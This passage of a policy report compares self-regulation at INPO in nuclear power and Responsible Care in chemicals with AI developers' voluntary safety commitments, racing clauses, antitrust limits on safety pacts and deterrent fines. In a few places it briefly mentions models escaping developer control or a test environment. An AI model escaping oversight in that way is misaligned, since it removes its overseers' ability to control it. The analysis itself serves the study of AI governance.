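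The rivals have money at stake as well as pride. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners share the costs of an accident above what the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger scornful of the federal regulator, calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that the industry fully grasped it only after Three Mile Island. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary only in theory. Insurers can also charge more for a plant with a poor rating.

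The NRC can go further and shut a plant down. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO in depth, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" (quoted in King and Lenox). The NRC and INPO also work closely together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

### What happened at Peach Bottom

INPO's own pressure was too weak at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company. *Peach Bottom chronology*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, lists 431 shortfalls that INPO's inspectors found there, 141 of them involving staff performance. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman that standards were "unacceptably low" and that contamination might spread beyond the site.

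On 24 March 1987 the NRC learned that control room operators had been seen sleeping on duty at a Philadelphia Electric Company plant. A week later it ordered the company to shut down the only reactor still running there within 36 hours, according to an NRC notice to other plants. The commission no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would operate the plant safely, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). It blamed the company's management as well as the operators.

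INPO kept pressing the company while the plant was closed. In January 1988 Pate sent it another letter, which described "serious performance problems". INPO also called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" (quoted in Three Mile Island Alert, 2019). The company's president, John Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC on January 29. He wrote in his covering note that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin, 1988), and he resigned five days later.

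The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989, after the company reported radical changes. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that NRC staff had found a lax "culture" in which people ignored problems or failed to notice them.

Pate's criticism of a fellow member fits the idea of a joint commitment. But the company apparently did not accept such a commitment, since the serious changes came only after the NRC had closed the plant. INPO's January letter may well have hastened Austin's departure, but by then the company also needed the NRC's permission to earn money from its reactors again. King and Lenox write that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC closed one of the two plants after its own inspection, but they name neither. At Peach Bottom, the report of sleeping operators seems to have been the immediate cause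 of the shutdown.

### How much credit INPO deserves

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the nuclear companies' shared fate, is the fullest account of INPO's early years. Drawing on more than 100 interviews, Rees found that safety practices before Three Mile Island had been appalling, and he regards INPO's self-regulation as a surprising success. Interviews are a good way to learn how INPO persuaded companies to change, but they cannot measure how much safer it made the plants.

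One common measure of performance is the capacity factor, the electricity reactors generate as a share of what they could generate at full power all year. The American average was below 60% in 1980. By 2025 it had reached 92.7%, according to a presentation from the Washington Public Ports Association (2026). Fewer breakdowns and emergency shutdowns raise the figure, but so do refuelling faster and closing plants that perform badly. The number of reactors fell from 104 to 94 after the oil spill inquiry. A high capacity factor also mainly indicates reliability, and a company could raise it in the short run by postponing safety work.

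By a more direct measure, no American power reactor has melted down since 1979, in more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). If the true rate were one meltdown per 1,300 reactor-years, there would be only about a 5% chance of a record this clean, so the record is fairly good evidence that meltdowns are now rarer than that. It does not show who made them rare, since the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained decades of experience. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place said that "utility teams deserve the bulk of the credit".

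No similar plants stayed outside INPO, so researchers lack the comparison group they would normally use. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, note that almost all firms in a concentrated industry tend to join a self-regulation scheme at once, which makes its effects hard to identify. The chemical industry is easier to study because most firms never joined its scheme.

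### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Public opinion was a large part of the reason. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one firm's accident could ruin a careful firm's reputation. Nash found that trade associations impose such codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

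Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices between them. Like the management-based laws on AI, it mostly required firms to plan and let them set their own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

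Each year a company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. It preferred to help slow members, an approach one of its directors described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was that competition law limits how far rivals can punish one another.

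King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. The researchers gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

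Firms were more likely to join if they had high emissions by this measure, operated in dirtier parts of the industry, were larger or had well-known names. Heavy polluters had the most to learn from the scheme, but also the most to gain from looking like other firms. King and Lenox call this effect a "smoke screen", because outsiders who see two companies following the same code may stop asking which of them pollutes more.

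Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar facilities. After 1990 the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest, as one explanation, that the scheme drew attention to the firms outside it. The slower relative improvement was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for fixed differences between firms, so they advise caution about concluding that membership made firms worse, but are more confident that it did not make them better. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, nearly halved over the decade, so a trade association that published only its members' progress could have made the scheme look like a success.

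Gamper-Rabindran and Finger saw two weaknesses in this study. Firms that chose to join may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their pollution. King and Lenox also estimated the size of facilities in some years from a production figure that companies reported inconsistently. A 20% fall might appear as 0.8, 8 or 80.

To address the first weakness, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger predicted a firm's membership partly from the circumstances of its other plants. In their example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the whole company to join Responsible Care, but would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant polluted less after the company joined for that reason, the scheme would be a plausible cause. The results could be wrong if Dow copied cleaner techniques from one plant to the other, though statistical tests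 did not detect such a problem. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also replaced the doubtful production figures with yearly employee counts.

In an early draft, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no significant average effect on pollution per employee. The likely range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The version they published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms, and they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so this would have cancelled roughly four years of that decline. The size of the harm is uncertain because the estimates differed so much between versions, but neither version supports the claim that Responsible Care reduced pollution on average.

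In a companion study of 2,963 plants, the same two researchers found a much better result for accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%, though a different statistical method gave about 0.7. Firms seem to have followed the scheme more closely where it also served their own interests. An explosion can destroy a company's own equipment and kill its staff, while most of the harm from legal pollution falls on other people.

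### What outside certification changed

In 1992 a campaign group tested how open the members were by telephoning 192 facilities with nine questions about policies that Responsible Care required them to make public (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other chemical companies in 1996, but when the group repeated its test in 1998, just a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information.

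In 2002 the association approved certification by outside bodies. It used the change to answer its critics (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Certification became mandatory in 2005. Every member had to complete a first round by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

Certification does not appear to have made much difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no discernible average effect on emissions, although an earlier draft had suggested a reduction. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over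 the same years. Its 2014 draft suggested that firms already had enough reason of their own to prevent accidents.

A likely reason for the disappointing result on pollution is that certifiers checked management systems, and the codes still set no emissions level. A company could pass by showing it had a procedure for reducing waste. The yearly audits in Illinois's AI law have a similar weakness.

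The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes favourable totals. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that sulphur oxide emissions had fallen 45% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 facilities underwent outside audits. Hazardous air pollutants rose 2%, but the number of facilities reporting them grew 14%, so the average per reporting facility fell about 11%. Without data on comparable firms outside the scheme, these figures do not show what Responsible Care contributed.

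### Identity or incentives

The industries differed in almost every respect that the theories treat as important:

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of firms** | 26 utilities around 2010 | About 1,500 in King and Lenox's sample, roughly a tenth of them members |
| **Competition** | Limited by government regulation in INPO's early years | Strong |
| **Visibility of conduct** | Long inspections by INPO, plus federal inspectors | Mostly self-assessment at first; public data on toxic emissions |
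| **Sanctions** | Embarrassment before peers, insurance problems, closure by the NRC | Gentle pressure, and a threat of expulsion that nobody had carried out by 2000 |
| **Shared fate** | Joint liability for accidents, and one accident could threaten every plant | A common reputation, which mattered less to obscure or diversified firms |

The case for identity begins in the 1970s, before Three Mile Island. Federal officials could already close a dangerous plant, yet by Rees's account safety practices were appalling, so the government's powers alone had not produced good conduct. INPO then brought in people with a common naval background and a strong sense of what a professional operator should do. It criticised bad plants as an embarrassment to everyone, and executives seem to have cared what their peers thought. Rees calls this "communitarian" regulation. Staff may also tell an inspector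 from their own profession things they would hide from a government official, and a proud operator may take care during the many months without an inspector.

Supporters of incentives can answer the point about the 1970s. If Devanney is right that utilities had not understood their joint liability, the accident changed what they believed carelessness would cost them, even though the law stayed the same. Their new concern for each other's safety could then have been self-interest. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the presidential commission on the oil spill concluded that utilities formed INPO because it was in their interest, and that an industry's reputation ultimately depends on its "lowest-performing members".

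Responsible Care also fits poorly with the identity theory. Chemical companies had a common code, faced the same hostile public and held thousands of meetings a year at which leading firms could shame or teach the laggards. King and Lenox tested whether such influences could work without formal penalties, and found no sign that they had reduced pollution. The scheme's better record on accidents also counts against the theory, since the same companies did more about the danger that threatened their own plants. This comparison is only suggestive, because the estimates for accidents vary so much and Li and colleagues found no clear benefit in later years.

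Incentives probably explain more of the difference between the industries than identity does. Olson's theory fits both the weak results in chemicals, a large, competitive industry without penalties, and the stronger results in nuclear power, a small industry with penalties. Peach Bottom also suggests that INPO's criticism had limited effect until the NRC acted. Identity may still have made INPO better than an ordinary inspectorate. Because the two industries differ in five ways at once, comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered. A firmer test would need a scheme with a strong common culture and no penalties, or one with penalties and a weak common culture.

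King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who can investigate a firm and have no stake in its success. Outsiders who check only procedures may achieve little, judging by the later evidence on certification.

The oil spill commission considered whether oil companies should create an INPO of their own. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any such body to work alongside strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). The Oil & Gas Journal listed obstacles: the industry has more firms and more varied technology than nuclear power, joint action by competitors raises antitrust concerns, and companies would worry about revealing trade secrets. The commission nonetheless called its chapter on the industry *Safety is not proprietary*, meaning that companies should not keep safety lessons to themselves.

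Frontier AI developers are similar in number to the utilities, but they compete about as hard as the chemical companies. Their trade secrets are also worth far more than most utilities' operating methods, although several developers have made joint promises on safety. Their fates are probably less closely tied than those of reactor owners, since no law makes one developer pay for another's accident, and a rival's disgrace might even bring a developer new customers. An INPO for AI would therefore need a strong regulator behind it. The European Commission can already restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but the main American state laws give officials no comparable power.

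## AI developers' joint promises, from the White House to Seoul

Before any law required them to, leading AI developers promised governments that they would test their models, protect them from theft and hold back the most dangerous ones. They made most of these promises to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Researchers have since found large gaps in the companies' evidence of what they did and in the commitments in their safety frameworks. Several companies also reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival took more risk. By late 2026 they were discussing common standards, and customers had sued four of them, alleging that they had agreed to slow down.

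### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight promises. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangers, share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

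The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect. They mostly decided for themselves what was enough to keep them. A promise to "empower" trust and safety teams, for instance, did not specify a budget or a right to stop a release. The White House did not set up a system to monitor the results.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed in Seoul in May 2024 and a few others joined later, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to set its own thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

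### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave the company a point for each indicator these showed it had met. Two researchers scored every case separately. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

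OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, then Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, had the six highest scores. The forum's members are also the companies with the most advanced models and probably the most to publish about them, so the scores don't show that membership made them more careful.

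The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but this does not match the scores it reports for individual companies.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is misleading because half of the companies made no models of that kind and most of those still received the points.

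A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may still have done something. Apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish proof, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores also cannot show whether a company did anything it would not have done without the promise.

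### Scoring the safety frameworks

The Seoul promise to publish a framework was easy to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 signatories that published one and six that did not, including the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). They weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. They took marks off where a company wrote that it "may" do something rather than that it "will".

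| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% each |
| xAI, Nvidia | 16% each |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

Some of the lowest scores were for the thresholds that the Seoul promise depends on. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none combined the probability of a harm with its severity. Without a definition of intolerable risk, a company can hardly break its promise to stay below it. None scored above 10% on setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as the share of attacks they must stop. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

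Anthropic scored 80% in one study and 34% in the other mainly because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues gave credit for evidence of a constructive step, while Stelling and colleagues compared written commitments with practices that other industries had developed over decades. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for a young field. But a company that copied the best provision any of the 12 companies had written on each subject would have scored 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to be by choice. Some of those provisions may have been easy to promise, since 16 of the 65 top scores came from outside the five leading developers, and a company with a weaker model is less likely to have to act on its promises.

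These scores are also based on documents, so they underrate careful companies that write little and overrate those that write well but ignore their own text. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the customary report. Companies also get credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to be useful. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, although it disclosed this and published its reasons for every score.

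Two of the frameworks became weaker while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. xAI promised in its February 2025 draft that outside experts would test its safeguards, but dropped this promise from the August version. In the third version of its framework, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold of roughly doubling the pace of AI research with "substantially accelerating" it. Neither study covers the revisions companies made in 2026.

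### When a rival takes more risk

The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework also lets the company justify a release on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors have already created. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements after a rival's riskier release, a clause that Fortune (2025) reported had drawn criticism. OpenAI explained in April 2025 that it must first confirm that the risks have really changed, and that it must stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause.

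The argument for such clauses is that a careful company can lose customers and researchers to a careless one without making anyone safer. Whether this is right depends on the type of danger. If one model already gives criminals instructions for a weapon, a second model that does the same adds fairly little danger. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, each careless developer adds a separate chance of disaster. If two models each have an independent 2% chance of causing one, the combined risk is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, so the second company's decision to relax nearly doubles the risk.

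The effect on the companies can be shown with invented numbers for what two developers, A and B, earn in a year:

| | B keeps strong safeguards | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps strong safeguards** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 8 |
| **A relaxes** | A earns 8, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

Suppose A promises to keep strong safeguards whatever happens. B gets 8 if it relaxes its own safeguards and 6 if it keeps them, so it relaxes, and A gets only 1. Now suppose A protects itself with a clause that lets it relax if B does. If A responds at once, B can expect only 3 from relaxing, so it does better to keep its safeguards.

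This works only if A notices quickly. If A takes a fraction *t* of the year to respond, B earns 8*t* + 3(1 − *t*), or 3 + 5*t*, which is more than 6 once *t* exceeds 0.6, or about seven months. If a head start is worth more, A must respond sooner. For example, if B earned at a rate of 20 while ahead, it would gain by relaxing if A took more than about two months to respond. OpenAI's duty to confirm that the risks have changed guards against a hasty decision, but it also gives a careless rival more time.

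The same clause can let both companies weaken their safeguards. Suppose B has not relaxed its safeguards, but A wrongly judges B's new model unsafe and weakens its own. B sees this and uses its own clause to do the same, and both end up earning 3. Neither has broken its promise, and neither wants to restore its safeguards first, because it would earn 1 until the other followed. The danger is greatest when companies can't see each other's safeguards, as is often the case with models still in development. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can weaken its safeguards, but the most careless company then sets that limit.

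### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It cites a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

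Some of the policy's promises still depend on what rivals do. Two cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their overall level of safety. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to adopt any rival's safeguard that is much better than its own and has a similar cost, though without necessarily delaying anything.

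| | OpenAI's April 2025 framework | Anthropic's July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | Sufficient safeguards before deploying a High model, and during development of a Critical one | The company's own published plans, with stricter recommendations for the industry |
| **What rivals' conduct changes** | A riskier release by a rival allows OpenAI to relax | Strong safeguards at all relevant rivals, or a clear lead over them, oblige Anthropic to delay if it falls short |
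| **If rivals' conduct is unclear** | The original requirement stands | Neither promise to delay applies |

The last row matters most, because developers often do not know what their rivals are doing. OpenAI's text keeps the safeguards in place when the evidence is poor, while Anthropic's lets the company continue. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises do not cover, but an outsider could not hold it to that.

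The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic explained its reasons publicly, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained changes at other companies. But it conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and its previous policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival developed dangerous abilities without equivalent protections. Anthropic could reply that this exception came too late to help a company that had paused while its rivals were still catching up. Even so, it could have kept the pause as the default and listed the circumstances in which it would not have to pause.

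Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, but this may not make Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy enforceable. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and covers SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so it can apparently change one without changing the other.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had also stopped some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a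 coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity as reasons for urgency. The written threshold therefore seems to have had some influence on the company's decisions, although the attack would have been a strong reason to slow down even without it. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave Astra, by then called GPT-6.1 Astra, as an example of a model the company had held back to meet its safety standards, and added that the company now required safety cases.

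### Five conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list five conditions that make rivals more likely to develop AI responsibly on the understanding that others will too. Four correspond to the payoffs in the table above. Companies should gain a lot if all are careful (*shared upside*), lose little if they are careful and others are not (*low exposure*), gain little if they are careless and others are careful (*low advantage*), and lose a lot if all are careless (*shared downside*). The fifth is *high trust* that the others will do their part.

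Trust is still low. OpenAI says it paused training without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). As a step towards a common yardstick, the company has published its models' scores on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But outsiders cannot verify the scores, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes they are hard to compare between companies. A proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might help more. In an essay on 12 September 2026, he called on the industry to slow down and asked developers to give independent evaluators lasting access to their systems, similar to employees' access. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to bring in such evaluators.

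The companies at least say they see a shared benefit. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably to Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a later proposal in which OpenAI asked for common standards that would require developers to show their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new level of capability. OpenAI argued that the standards would stop careful companies from falling behind, but it did not specify who would enforce the limits.

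Developers seem able to tolerate the competitive risk of a short pause. OpenAI said that stopping work on its most capable models in September hurt it competitively, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any security incident. Both companies went on competing afterwards. A year-long pause would be a much harder test.

The advantage a company gains by being the only careless one is probably large and growing. Askell and colleagues warned that a race to the bottom on safety is more likely when the first company to reach a new ability gains a lasting lead, though they noted that later companies can often copy the leader cheaply. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Amodei argued in an essay that AI systems now help build their successors, which shortens the time between generations. If so, a lead of a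 few months could grow rather than fade.

A catastrophe would be a heavy loss for everyone, so all AI developers have a stake in avoiding one. They have less of a shared stake in smaller accidents. The attack on Hugging Face brought the whole industry under scrutiny, but California sued only OpenAI.

On this evidence, the industry partly meets one or two of the conditions but fails those on trust and the advantage from racing. The voluntary pauses show that developers sometimes give up an advantage anyway. Askell and colleagues made the pessimistic assumption that companies are driven by profit, though they did not believe it. They warned that the assumption can be self-fulfilling, since a developer that expects its rivals to cheat has a reason to cheat first.

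### When an agreement on safety may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bars competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. A company may slow its AI development on its own, but the law firm Holland & Knight points out that a joint promise to do so could count as an agreement to restrict output or hold back innovation. An existing law on cooperative research gives companies only partial protection.

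On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that their evidence includes the chief executives' public replies to the essay and a July statement by senior staff at several companies. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. They may struggle to prove that approving of an essay amounts to an agreement, but a company's lawyers might still advise against safety talks just to avoid the cost of such a case.

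Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI did not think one was necessary. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that the three were also working on an industry standards body. These talks appear to concern cooperation on safety rather than a general slowdown, which may explain why OpenAI was less worried.

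Officials have mostly agreed with OpenAI about the law, though with less goodwill. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. Both remarks appear in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which describes two ways to get more certainty without a new law. Companies can ask the department to review a specific plan in advance, or the agencies can issue guidance like their 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks.

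The 2014 statement would fit the sharing of technical information much better than agreements on release dates. A developer that tells its rivals how an agent escaped from a test environment is doing what banks and power companies already do when they share information about threats. The statement does not clearly cover an agreement among several developers that none will release a model until all have fixed the weakness. As guidance from officials, it also doesn't bind private plaintiffs like the four subscribers. The agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors would have offered some help, but the Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024.

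Only Congress could remove the risk of private lawsuits. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an effort to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. By early November the House had passed its version, but the Senate had not begun debating its own, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The senators' proposal covers the exchange of warnings but would not obviously protect an agreement to slow down. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption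 that would protect such an agreement.

### Could a safety pact shelter a cartel?

Supporters of legal change, such as Schnabel and Crane (2026) in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, want to keep competition law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a "ruse".

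The suspicion is reasonable, because a safety pact and a cartel can have the same payoffs for the companies. In the payoff table, both developers earn more when both hold back than when both race. The same could be true of two companies that agreed to delay better products just to save money. The difference is whether the public gets enough extra safety to make up for slower progress, which the companies' profits don't measure.

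A pact could also keep out newcomers. *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold has some influence over when a competitor's model may pass it. For example, three large developers could agree on a test that costs $50 million to run, which they could afford but a start-up could not. The newsletter also cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives members of a security consortium exclusive access to a powerful model for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Restricting such a model may well be prudent, but it also gives the members a commercial advantage.

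A joint safety agreement is easier to defend under competition law if developers let an outside body write a containment test, open it to any company at a modest price, publish the method, and each decide separately what to release. These terms would make it harder to exclude rivals or fix release dates, but a careless developer could still ignore the result. Making the agreement binding would prevent that but raise the competition law problem again. Competition law similarly limited how far the chemical companies in Responsible Care could punish one another. If a legislature required every developer to pass the test, the companies would not need an agreement.

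## Penalties, supervision and rewards: when compliance pays

Even if a law required every developer to pass the same safety test, a developer might skip it if doing so cost less than complying. Economists usually compare what a company gains by breaking a rule with what it can expect to lose. By that measure, California's fines are far too small to deter a frontier developer on their own, while the EU's could be large enough if officials catch violations fairly often. Governments can also make compliance more worthwhile through measures such as closer supervision, bad publicity and tax breaks.

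### When a fine is large enough

Let *g* be what a company gains by breaking a rule, *F* the fine, and *p* the probability that the company pays it. A company that cares only about money will comply if *pF* is greater than *g*. Here *p* is the probability that someone notices the violation and that officials then bring a case, win it, and collect the fine.

Suppose a developer would save $50 million by releasing a model without a safeguard. California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, $1 million, would not deter it even if it were certain to pay. If the developer had a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million. That fine would deter it if *p*, the probability of a penalty, were above 50/600, so officials would have to penalise more than one such violation in 12. If they usually imposed only a sixth of the maximum, they would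 have to penalise more than half.

Small fines can add up when violations are repeated. If California's attorney general proved 60 separate violations, the fines could total $60 million. Even then, complying would look cheaper to the developer only if it thought the state was more than 83% likely to win on all of them.

### What the formula leaves out

An order to withdraw a model can cost a developer far more than a fine. If the model earns $500 million a month, a three-month withdrawal costs $1.5 billion, so a 3.4% chance of such an order outweighs the $50 million saving. A violation can also drive away customers and staff, but only if they hear about it.

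The formula also leaves out the fact that the people who decide whether to comply may not be the ones who pay the fine. A manager who skips a safeguard may collect a bonus this year and work elsewhere by the time the shareholders pay. China's testing rules partly address this by requiring named managers to sign the safety assessment. Raising the fine also gives a company more reason not to look for problems it might have to report.

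Fines work worst for the largest harms, because no company can lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 0.1% yearly risk of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $100 million (0.1% of $100 billion). It would therefore turn down a $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would save the public ten times its cost. Because a penalty for the catastrophe itself cannot solve this problem, the law has to penalise the missing safeguard before anything goes wrong, which is a good argument for duties to plan, test and report.

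### A weak standard in the wrong place

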